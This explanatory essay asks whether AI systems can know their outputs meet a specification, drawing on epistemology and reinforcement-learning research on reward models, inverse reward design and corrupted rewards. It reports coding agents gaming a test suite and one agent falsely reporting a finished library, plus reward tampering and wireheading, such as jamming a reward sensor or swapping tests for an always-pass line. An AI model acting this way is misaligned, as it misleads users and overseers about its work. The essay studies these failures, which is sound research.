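# How AI systems can know whether their outputs meet a specification

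## What would it mean for an AI system to know that an output meets its specification?

When a language model is asked to write an essay, a proof or a computer program, the request usually comes with requirements, and the model often finishes by reporting that it has met them. Even if the report is correct, the model may not *know* that it is. Whether it knows is a question partly for machine learning, where engineers build the tests and scores used to train and check models, and partly for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

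The claim at issue has the form "output *y*, given for request *x*, satisfies specification *S*". A specification is a set of requirements for an output, stated in a formal language or in ordinary words. Compliance means that the output satisfies those requirements, and a verdict is a judgement that it does or does not.

### An example: merging two lists

Suppose a user has two lists of dated records, say payments exported from two bank accounts. Each list is already in date order, and the user asks a model for a function that merges them into one. *S* has four clauses:

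1. The merged list is in date order.
2. Records with the same date keep their original order.
3. No record goes missing.
4. The function leaves the two input lists as they were.

Even this small specification is incomplete. Clause 2 determines the order of two payments from 3 May only if they came from the same list. If they came from different lists, they had no original order. The C++ standard's *Requirements for stable algorithms* has a separate rule for merges, which puts equivalent elements from the first list before those from the second. From here on, clause 2 includes that rule.

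The usual way to write the function is to compare the next record in each list, copy the earlier one into the result, step forward in that list, and repeat until both lists run out. On a tie, the function should take the record from the first list. It complies if it takes the first list's record whenever its date is `<=` the other date, but if it uses `<` instead, it puts the records in the wrong order for every tie between the lists.

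It also complies only because the lists arrive in date order, which the request states. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition: an implementation choice meets a requirement *under premises P* if its behaviour satisfies the requirement given *P*. The premises can come from the task description or, more problematically, from the agent's own conclusions. In one example, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash settled on a choice that it described in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The agent was judging whether someone would tolerate the choice rather than whether it complied, but the user may well receive the same report in either case.

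### What the user stated and what the user wanted

If the same payment appears in both exports, a function that keeps both copies meets *S* even if the user wanted to see the payment once. The user can reasonably complain, but the fault is in *S*.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one interpretation gives [1,2,3,4], while another gives [1,3,4] because it removes every number that occurs more than once. The request's wording allows both, so only the user can say which was meant.

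A specification written in a formal language is precise but can still be wrong. Lecture notes from Northeastern University point out that if a sorting function only has to output an ordered list of integers, a function that returns just the first item qualifies. There is a subtler gap in the Quicksort *Case Study* from the tutorial for F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The tutorial proves that the output is sorted and has exactly the same members as the input, then points out that a function could still meet this specification while keeping only one of several identical elements. If clause 3 had that form, a merge function could drop one of two identical payments and still have a machine-checked proof of compliance. Requiring the number of occurrences to match fixes this. Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of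 two lists that reviewers had labelled "strong", even though an empty list satisfies it for any inputs.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this. A formal specification will often leave out part of what the user intended, so many programs satisfy it. Rereading the user's description is unlikely to reveal what is missing, because anything the description made plain would already be in the specification. Asking the user works better. TiCoder, a system Lahiri discusses, looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct evaluations of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

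Knowing that *y* satisfies *S* is different from knowing that *S* captures what the user wanted. The user is the authority on the second but can easily be wrong about the first, which is the one discussed here.

### How a reward signal trains a model

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. Given a request, it assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and one is sampled. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a request, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. A grader is anything that produces verdicts or scores, such as a test suite, a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which developers train to predict how good an output is. The number the algorithm uses to make the adjustment is called the reward signal. *Evidentialism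 about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the reward function as the central component of the reinforcement learning framework.

Let π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives output *y* for request *x*, and let *r*(*x*,*y*) be the reward the grader assigns to that output. Training adjusts θ to make the average of *r*(*x*,*y*) high. The specification *S* does not appear in this average, so it affects training only to the extent that the grader's scores follow it.

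A grader might run ten test merges and give a reward of 1 if all ten succeed and 0 otherwise. If none of the ten contains a tie between the lists, the `<=` and `<` versions both get 1, and training makes both more probable. The model also doesn't ordinarily see its reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to change the model's parameters, and once the model is in use there is usually no reward.

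Some researchers hold that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximisation of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call this the reward hypothesis and list it among the dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Even if the hypothesis is true, the signal from this particular test suite may not be the right one, and a mismatch between signal and aim matters in practice. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task, five of them involving no coding, in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight.

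### The system, the grader and the user

The system that produced an output, the grader that scored it and the user who asked for it may each judge whether it complies. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) describe an experiment in which these judgements differ. They gave coding agents, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, a working data table written for one web framework and asked them to reproduce its behaviour in another. The instructions called for a library of reusable parts and explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo. A suite of 222 tests checked the behaviour by operating a demo page.

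In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and were told to stop once they believed the work was complete and correct. They produced real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the tests. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked. Eleven did, and scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven runs, the demo page did some of the library's job, and the corresponding part of the library was missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the unused code. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed. One agent reported a finished table with sorting, selection and resizing, and 222 passed tests (the researchers counted 221), but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library directory.

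The test suite correctly measured what it tested, but the instructions also explicitly required the missing library. The agent's verdict was false, and a user who read only the report and the score would have agreed with it. Eighteen runs on one task cannot show how common this is, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open. The runs do show that a system can judge its output compliant and get a near-perfect score when the output doesn't comply.

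### Evidence, belief and truth

Evidence for a claim is whatever supports it. Passed tests are evidence that an output meets its specification, and the model's own confidence may be too. Evidence is fallible if one could have it even though the claim is false. A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident a judge is. Outright belief is closer to a commitment. An engineer can be 90% confident that a function handles ties and still not be ready to sign off on it.

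A justified belief is one that the judge bases on good grounds; it is not enough to have them. For example, an agent that reports success every time is not justified in doing so, even when it has run an excellent test suite and the tests passed, because it did not base its verdict on the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows a claim if and only if the claim is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. Most epistemologists accept that each condition is necessary, but few now think the three together are sufficient. They had people in mind, and whether a model has beliefs is a separate question, so for the moment we can treat the model's verdict as its belief. The truth condition applies to machines unchanged, because whether a function reverses ties doesn't depend on who judges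 it. If the function does reverse them, nobody can know that it complies, however many tests it has passed.

This presupposes that there is a fact about compliance. If *S* had a fifth clause, "the code is easy to read", some functions would plainly satisfy it, some would plainly fail, and some would be borderline. If the clause were merely ambiguous, the user could say which meaning was intended, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a speaker cannot settle a borderline case that way. The user could announce that "easy to read" will mean "under thirty lines", but that would be a new requirement. The entry also applies this point to knowledge, using the example of a ferry owner who admits that the boat is only borderline seaworthy and so can no longer claim to know that it is fit to sail.

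Philosophers disagree about why. On one view, there is no fact to know, so the truth condition fails. Epistemicists, such as Watson in *Vagueness*, hold that every borderline claim is true or false, though it may be impossible to find out which. The two views have much the same consequence for a system trying to determine whether it has complied. Dorr (2003) reports in *Vagueness Without Ignorance* that almost everyone who has written on the question finds it obvious that nobody, or at least no ordinary human being, knows a claim whose truth is indeterminate. His own theory conflicts with that principle because he denies that ignorance is what stops people from answering yes or no.

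The principle should extend to machines if usage has left the matter unsettled, because there is then no further fact to discover, even with more computing power. An epistemicist can't extend it as readily, because on that view there is a hidden fact, and the principle covers machines only if whatever keeps people from knowing that fact also keeps machines from knowing it.

Dorr's example of a glass also suggests that a good verdict would distinguish not knowing the answer from facing a borderline case. Someone who can see only that a glass is between 60% and 70% full should answer "I don't know" when asked whether it is at least 65% full. If asked whether it is "pretty full", the same person would mislead by saying "I don't know" and would do better to say "it's a borderline case". A grader that can return only pass or fail cannot make this distinction, and a probability of 0.5 could mean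 either.

### Knowing on evidence that leaves error possible

Suppose now that *S* is precise and the function complies. Infallibilists hold that the system can know this only if its evidence rules out every possibility of failure. Fallibilists think evidence that leaves error possible can be enough for knowledge, and almost all contemporary epistemologists consider themselves fallibilists, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism*.

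The best reason for infallibilism is that the alternative sounds wrong. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive Knowledge*, asks contented fallibilists to listen again to the sentence "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error." Similarly, "The model knows that the function complies, but the function may reverse ties" sounds as if the speaker is taking back the first half.

The best reason for fallibilism is that infallibilism leads to scepticism. Lewis mentions the possibility of conspiracies and hallucinogens in the tap water, and a programmer would think of a faulty compiler or a mistake in the expected test results. Hardly any evidence rules out all of these, so under infallibilism human engineers would not know that their programs work either, and hardly anyone would know anything about the world. As for the odd sentence, fallibilists reply that a sentence can be odd to assert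 and still be true. For example, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd to say, but it describes a possible situation.

Lewis tries to find a position between the two. On his definition, someone knows a claim if and only if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except for possibilities that we are properly ignoring. One of his rules is that we can never properly ignore the possibility that actually obtains. So if the function does reverse ties, the system cannot know that the function complies by ignoring ties. Norton (2026), in *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, objects that deciding what we may ignore is itself a fallible inference, so the definition only moves the fallibility elsewhere. That is a fair objection to using the definition as a method for reaching certainty. It has less force against the definition as an account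 of what knowledge is, since Lewis says that the subject may be unable to tell which possibilities are properly ignored.

Once the text of a function and a precise specification are fixed, compliance is a mathematical matter, so a function that complies could not have failed to. If fallible evidence is evidence that could be present even when the claim is false, then even a hunch that such a function complies would strictly count as infallible. For beliefs about mathematics, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests asking instead whether the way the belief was formed can lead to false beliefs. Passing ten tests that include no tie is fallible evidence in this sense, because the `<` version also passes them.

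Suppose the model answers the request twice, writing `<=` the first time and `<` the second. Both functions pass the ten tests, and the model reports with equal confidence that each meets the specification, but only the first report is true. An infallibilist will say that the model knows in neither case. A fallibilist can say that it may know in the first case, but has to explain how, because the evidence is the same in both.

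Norton would avoid the problem by dropping the truth condition, so that knowledge is just well-justified belief. He argues that an inquirer who has gathered the evidence has no further way to check for truth, and that only the storyteller in a philosopher's example can announce that the belief happened to be true. But then a well-supported report on the `<` version could count as knowledge too, which is of little use to someone whose payments are in the wrong order. Software also has people in something like the storyteller's position, though they are fallible. An auditor, for example, can run an eleventh test that includes a tie.

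Requiring the belief to be true is not enough either. Norton retells a case of Bertrand Russell's in which someone reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. The belief is true and rests on ordinary good grounds, yet Russell denies that it is knowledge. A model is in much the same position if it correctly picked `<=` over `<` effectively at random, then passed ten tests that either operator would pass. If a more careful model passes the same tests and does know its output is correct, the difference has to lie in something like how it chose the operator, or whether it would have noticed the wrong one.

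## Is reward what success consists in, or evidence of success?

The `<=` and `<` functions both got a reward of 1 from the ten test merges without ties. Both succeeded if success means getting the reward. But if success means meeting the specification, the reward was only evidence of success, and the `<` function got it without meeting the specification.

The online commenter paul_dfr, evidently the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, calls a reward signal *constitutive* if the agent is optimising for the signal itself, and *evidential* if the agent uses it to learn about something else. For the user who wrote *S*, a reward can only be evidential, because *S* already defines compliance. It is less obvious which it is for the system.

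### One number with two jobs

Standard reinforcement learning gives both jobs to one number. Temporal-difference learning, a common method, shows this clearly. The agent keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the total reward to expect from situation *s* onwards. When it moves from *s* to *s*′ and receives reward *r*, it computes an error

δ = [*r* + *V*(*s*′)] − *V*(*s*)

and adds δ to *V*(*s*). (Practical versions usually add only a fraction of δ and give later rewards less weight.) In an example from de Font-Reaulx, a mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese, with *r* = 1. If all the estimates start at 0, then δ = 1 and the value of the sound rises to 1.

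Here *r* is both the data that updates the estimate and the quantity being estimated. Suppose the cheese is slowly poisoning the mouse but still produces *r* = 1. By the algorithm's standard, a value of 1 for the sound is exactly right, and so is a predicted value of 1 for the `<` function. The reward hypothesis that Abel and colleagues describe extends this reading to all goals.

### De Font-Reaulx's evidentialism

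De Font-Reaulx's theory is primarily about people and animals. It starts from the question of what, if anything, in us corresponds to reward. The answer should be simple enough for innate signals to supply, but also something an agent could be trying to achieve. Nativists identify reward with the signals that food, sex and bodily harm trigger innately. This fits temporal-difference learning well, but it implies that science and love are only means to those signals, and that the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. Others identify reward with achieving acquired goals, such as proving a theorem. But acquiring a goal seems to be a learning process, and learning already needs a target.

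He solves this by separating the two jobs. He treats reward signals as evidence about a latent (not directly observed) quantity he calls basic value, which is what the mind is trying to achieve. He compares this to seeing depth. An object produces a signal on the retina, and the visual system uses that signal to represent the object's distance, not the state of the retina. Other information can also correct the mind's representation of value. Someone who wants a donut and then reads "600 calories" may want it less, although no new reward signal has arrived.

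Basic value doesn't have to be a real feature of the world. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy.

In the formal version, a latent parameter θ fixes the basic value *u*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*,*a*,*s*′) of taking action *a* in situation *s* and ending up in *s*′. (From here on, θ no longer stands for a language model's adjustable parameters.) After each step the agent receives an observation *o*, and updates its degrees of belief *b*(θ) by Bayes' rule:

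*b*<sub>new</sub>(θ) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*,*a*,*s*′,θ) × *b*<sub>old</sub>(θ)

The agent raises or lowers its credence in each hypothesis about θ according to how probable the observation was under that hypothesis. If its model is well specified and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the true θ.

An agent can also get there without Bayes' rule. It can put *o* where *r* used to be in the temporal-difference update, and its estimates will still converge on the right values, at least when it stores a separate value for each situation. The condition is that the signal is unbiased, meaning that its average, given what happened, equals the basic value of what happened:

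E[*o* | *s*,*a*,*s*′] = *u*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*,*a*,*s*′)

Noise then averages out. De Font-Reaulx's example of failure is an agent whose target is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar.

### What carries over to AI

The mathematics also applies to language models, because nothing in it is specific to brains. But even if animals represent a latent value, as the psychological thesis claims, that is no reason to think a language model does.

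Even if a model does treat reward as evidence of a latent quantity, that quantity might not be compliance. Basic value is whatever the agent is actually optimising for, and Kurt shows how odd that can be. Developers would have to get the system to aim at compliance before reward could be evidence of compliance from the system's own point of view.

The convergence condition is also stricter than it looks when the target is pass or fail. Let *u* be 1 if the output complies and 0 if it doesn't, and let the grader's score lie between 0 and 1. A score in that range can average 1 only if it is always 1, and 0 only if it is always 0, so only a perfect grader is unbiased. Ranking outputs requires much less. If a grader passes 90% of compliant outputs and 20% of the others, regardless of the kind of output, compliant outputs still score higher on average and training favours them. Errors that depend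 on the kind of output are a more serious problem. For example, the ten tests pass the `<` function every time, so running them again will not bring its average score closer to 0.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose now that θ is simply the quality of an output, on a continuous scale. Before any reward arrives, the system's belief about θ is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is

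*r* = θ + noise

where the noise is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The system observes *r* = 2. Because the two variances are equal, the prior belief and the observation get equal weight, so the new mean is halfway between 0 and 2, at 1. The new variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A system that took the reward as constitutive would just record a success of size 2. After *n* independent rewards with average *r̄*, the mean is *n r̄*/(*n* + 1) and the variance is 1/(*n* + 1), so the system closes in on the truth.

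Next, suppose the true quality is 0.5 and the grader adds a constant bias of 1.5 that the system doesn't know about. The rewards now average about 2, and as they accumulate, the system becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. After 99 rewards, its estimate is 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true quality is almost fifteen standard deviations away.

A more careful system might allow for a bias *b* and give it the same prior as θ, with mean 0 and variance 1. It can then learn from the rewards that θ + *b* is about 2, but not how much of the 2 comes from each. Because the priors are the same, it assigns half to each. As rewards accumulate, its estimate of θ approaches 1, and the variance falls toward 0.5 but never below it. An unlimited supply of rewards from a grader that may be biased in this way therefore reduces the system's uncertainty about θ exactly as much as one reward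 from the unbiased grader.

Other evidence could reveal the bias *b*, such as the score for an output whose quality the system already knows. A constant bias is harmless when the system only needs to tell which of two outputs is better, because it raises both scores equally. But compliance usually depends on how an output compares with a fixed requirement.

### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), nine years before de Font-Reaulx's talk, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues applied a similar idea to the whole reward function rather than to single scores. They proposed that a robot should treat the reward function a designer writes as an observation about what she wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

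"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who is building a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects dirt paths and lawns, and writes a reward that works well for them. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let *w* be the weights Alice intended, *w̃* the weights she wrote, and *M* the training environment. Let φ(*w̃*) be the average feature counts of the routes the robot takes in *M* when it follows *w̃*. The central assumption is that Alice is likelier to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour is, by her true standards, *in the training environment*:

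*P*(*w̃* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ(*w̃*))

The dot means multiplying each weight by its feature count and adding up the results, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. With β = 0 she writes at random. Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

*P*(*w* | *w̃*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(β *w* · φ(*w̃*)) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *Z*(*w*) adds up exp(β *w* · φ(*w*′)) over every reward *w*′ that Alice could have written.

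*M* contains no lava, so the lava count is 0 whichever reward the robot follows. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by 0 in both the exponential and *Z*(*w*), and drops out. If the prior treats lava separately from the other terrain, reading Alice's reward leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged, so a weight of 0 on lava in that reward is no evidence that lava is harmless.

This uncertainty protects the robot only if it affects the robot's choices. Suppose a shortcut across one lava square saves 2 points, and the robot thinks the lava weight is equally likely to be +10 or −10. The two possibilities average to zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample possible weights from its beliefs and choose the route with the best worst-case reward, so it goes round the lava. In their simplest simulations,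 which gave the robot a separate feature for lava, this reliably avoided the problem. It still helped when the robot had only raw sensor-like readings, but all the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three familiar types of terrain.

They also mention some limitations. A robot this cautious would avoid even an unexpected pot of gold. The method works only if the prior includes something close to the true reward, and its model of Alice's errors is simple and leaves out systematic ones. So the method handles situations she didn't anticipate better than errors she makes consistently.

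*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) added questions for the designer. In its example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward until the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, without noticing that she left out her dislike of overnight flights. The agent can infer from her reward that the $7 flight was best, but not how she would rank the others, so it asks her to choose between two rewards, one favoring a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Her choice reveals the missing preference. In tests with simulated designers, about five such questions, even randomly chosen ones, were enough to do better in new situations than the original method.

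The latent quantity in this work is what the designer wanted, not compliance with *S*, but the inference carries over if the test suite replaces the written reward and *S* replaces the intended one. The tie missing from the suite corresponds to the lava. A system that knows which merges the suite contains can infer that ten passes should not change its belief about ties.

### Learning from people, and from corrupted signals

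Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning goes further and treats a person's behaviour as evidence about the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The human knows the parameter θ that determines this reward, and the robot has to learn it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state of the world and its beliefs about θ.

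One of their examples shows how much depends on the human's reasons for acting. Paperclips are worth θ each and staples 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this would reasonably conclude that staples are clearly better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that wrongly assumed the human was just producing the best items would misread the same action.

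Early versions of the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game assumed that the human was rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed that assumption and solved the game with much less computation. The robot still needs some model of how the human chooses.

Sometimes the reward signal is faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a state's true reward from the observed reward, which a corruption function may have changed. In one example, a household robot learns that its reward sensor short-circuits whenever the robot is in the shower, and that the observed reward is then as high as it can be.

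If the reward readings could be corrupted in any way at all, the robot can't learn anything useful from them. For every possible world there is another in which each true reward *x* becomes 1 − *x* and a different corruption produces identical readings. The robot behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to the same total, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. It can't tell whether the false reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

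Everitt and colleagues compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. They proved that even if only a few states are corrupt and most are reasonably good, there are environments in which both agents do almost as badly as possible. The second agent settles on the state its beliefs favour, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it observes there will reveal the mistake. It is in the same position as the system that could not separate θ from *b*. They conclude that agents that use reward as evidence are not a fail-safe solution.

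They found a better remedy in decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. If at most *q* states distort the agent's readings, then a majority vote among readings about the shower from more than 2*q* different states gives its true reward. With one bad state, three readings are enough. The remedy assumes that errors come from where the agent is when it takes the reading, so it doesn't help when a supervisor has never thought about ties and would misjudge the `<` function from any state.

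### Would an agent that treats reward as evidence tamper with it?

An agent is gaming its reward if it writes a function to suit a weak test suite, and tampering with it if it replaces the tests with a line that always returns a pass. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and shows that an ordinary reward-maximising agent may have a reason to do it. Researchers often call it wireheading when an agent tampers to give itself maximum reward.

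De Font-Reaulx holds that a rational evidentialist agent would not wirehead, because that would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target. This sounds right, since someone who wants to lose weight doesn't get any closer to that goal by adjusting the bathroom scales.

But Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already described an agent that treats reward as evidence and wireheads anyway. The agent plays chess and is unsure which of two utility functions (rules for how good each outcome is) is true. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct one, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the other, under which losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and also jam its reward sensor at 1.

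To evaluate a plan, the agent predicts the outcome and the reward, works out what it would then believe about the utility functions, and scores the outcome by those future beliefs. If it reads a reward of 1 after losing, it will rule out the utility function that assigns −1 to losing and become certain that losing is worth +1. The plan therefore scores 1 and the neutral position scores 0, so the agent loses on purpose with a jammed sensor. Everitt and Hutter proved that, without a further constraint, any such agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

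The agent mistakenly treats the jammed sensor as if it still worked. A jammed sensor reads 1 whichever utility function is true, so the reading should leave the probabilities at 2/3 and 1/3. The plan is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent has no reason to choose it. De Font-Reaulx's claim therefore holds only for agents that know which of their actions spoil the evidence, which is a lot to require of a rational agent. Everitt and Hutter thought that a correct model of the sensor would probably solve the problem, but feared it would be too hard to specify. They instead allowed the agent to take an action only if the rewards it predicts match those its beliefs about utility would lead it to expect. This rule excludes jamming the sensor, because jamming makes a reading of 1 certain, while those beliefs give it a probability of only 1/3.

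The 2019 work on tampering reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In one of its examples, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function gives more reward for rocks. The agent can visit the user for a correction or change the settings itself. An ordinary agent sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. An agent that aims at the intended reward, and knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, goes to the user first. Under certain assumptions, its only reason to influence the user's data is to make it more informative. Even then, it might forcefully interrogate the user. And because nobody ever shows the agent the intended reward directly, it can't learn from experience how the user's data relates to that reward. The designer has to specify that relationship, and the agent will misjudge corrections if the designer gets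 it wrong.

Another approach is to design the learning process so that the agent gains nothing by interfering with it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a process *unriggable* if the agent cannot push it towards a reward function it prefers, and *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns depends only on the environment, not on its own actions.

No sensor model fixes a deeper problem. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, point out that an agent may conclude that what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this. For example, one hypothesis might be that the target is a correct merge, and another that the target is a reward of 1. Both predict the same rewards as long as the grader works, and both predict a 1 if the agent jams it. The likelihood ratio, which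 is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other, therefore stays at 1. An agent could treat every reward as evidence, reason flawlessly, and still end up believing that reward is what success consists in. Only its prior beliefs, or some source of information other than reward, could prevent that.

### Does the distinction show up in the algorithm?

The comment by paul_dfr appeared beneath *Reward Function Design*, a December 2025 post evidently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The person who replied, apparently Byrnes, rejected both readings. On this view, the reward function is just whatever function occupies that slot in the learning algorithm. How the trained agent relates to it is a question for computer science, and the answer varies by algorithm. The agent might not care about the reward function, or even be aware of it. In the post's example,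 many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to get addicted, although their innate reward system would score taking it as good.

The same reply-writer later asked for algorithms of each kind. paul_dfr offered standard temporal-difference learning for the constitutive kind, and suggested an agent that optimises for θ and observes *r* = θ + noise for the evidential kind. paul_dfr knew of no well-known algorithm that fits the evidential kind well, but thought that some Bayesian methods could be adapted and that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning uses similar ideas.

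That answer could have been stronger. Inverse reward design is a working algorithm that treats the written reward only as an observation about the intended one, and a robot using it avoids lava that it would drive into if it took the written reward literally. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines a setting in which the agent never perceives its reward directly and has to estimate it through experiments that may have downsides. The paper also derives a bound on how much the agent loses as a result.

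The objection has more force against the way developers usually train language models. De Font-Reaulx's own convergence result uses the ordinary temporal-difference update and reinterprets the number that goes into it. An engineer could relabel that number "evidence" without changing any code. Likewise, when a grader gives the `<` function a 1, nothing in the training algorithm represents whether the function actually complies, separately from the score. The trained model, unlike the training algorithm, has the request as input. If it reads clause 2 and notices that none of the ten tests contains a tie, it can discount the passes.

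## How much does a reward model's score show?

A test suite can score a merge function, but nobody can write a good test suite for an essay or a letter of complaint. For requests like these, developers often use a reward model's score as the reward signal in training, or to pick the best of several outputs. How the reward model was trained determines what a high score shows about compliance.

### Training on comparisons

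Reward models usually learn from comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. The reward model gives each output a score, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the gap between the scores into a probability. For request *x* and outputs *a* and *b*:

*P*(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*x*,*a*) − *r*(*x*,*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

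The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so it can convert the gap between the scores of *a* and *b* into a predicted probability that the annotator chooses *a*. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1.

If she chooses *a*, the loss, which is the penalty for a poor prediction, is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If she chooses *b*, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, which pushes the scores of chosen outputs up and the scores of rejected ones down. Comparisons that the reward model already predicts well hardly change it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models this way in *RewardBench 2*.

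Now add 100 to the score of every output for this request. The scores become 102 and 101, the gap is still 1, and neither the prediction nor the loss changes. The same goes for any constant *c*(*x*) that depends only on the request:

[*r*(*x*,*a*) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*,*b*) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*,*a*) − *r*(*x*,*b*)

A trained reward model's scores include some constant for each request, because the model has to return a number, but the comparisons did not determine that constant. A score of 2 may therefore go with a flawless output for one request and a failed one for another. To settle on one set of scores, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires them to sum to zero. Zero is then the average score of the items compared, which may be far from the line between compliance and failure.

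Annotators could also compare outputs for different requests, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out the theory allows. Enough such comparisons would leave one unknown constant for all requests instead of one for each, but the scores still wouldn't show which outputs meet the specification. Suppose one merge function loses records and reverses ties, while another only reverses ties. An annotator will prefer the function that keeps the records, and the reward model will learn to score it higher, although neither function complies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score has no probabilistic meaning of its own. Converting scores into probabilities requires a separate calibration step.

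### From a score to a probability

The simplest conversion is to choose a threshold and count any score above it as a pass. Suppose that, with the threshold in place, the grader passes 90% of compliant outputs and 20% of non-compliant ones. A pass is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as probable if the output complies as if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 4.5. By Bayes' rule:

odds of compliance after a pass = odds before × 4.5

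If 70% of outputs comply, the odds before the pass are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Afterwards they are 10.5, which is a probability of about 91%. If only 30% comply, the same pass from the same grader gives odds of 1.93 and a probability of about 66%. Counting 100 outputs shows why:

| Outputs that comply | Compliant outputs that pass | Non-compliant outputs that pass | Share of passes that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
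| 70 | 63 | 6 | 91% |
| 30 | 27 | 14 | 66% |

A passing grade is weaker evidence of compliance on a hard request, because most attempts don't comply, even if the grader is just as accurate. Failing grades are also informative. If 70% of outputs comply, one that gets a failing grade has only a 23% chance of complying.

The ratio of 4.5 is an average over many kinds of failure. A grader that ignores ties could have this ratio overall but a ratio of 1 for the choice between `<=` and `<`.

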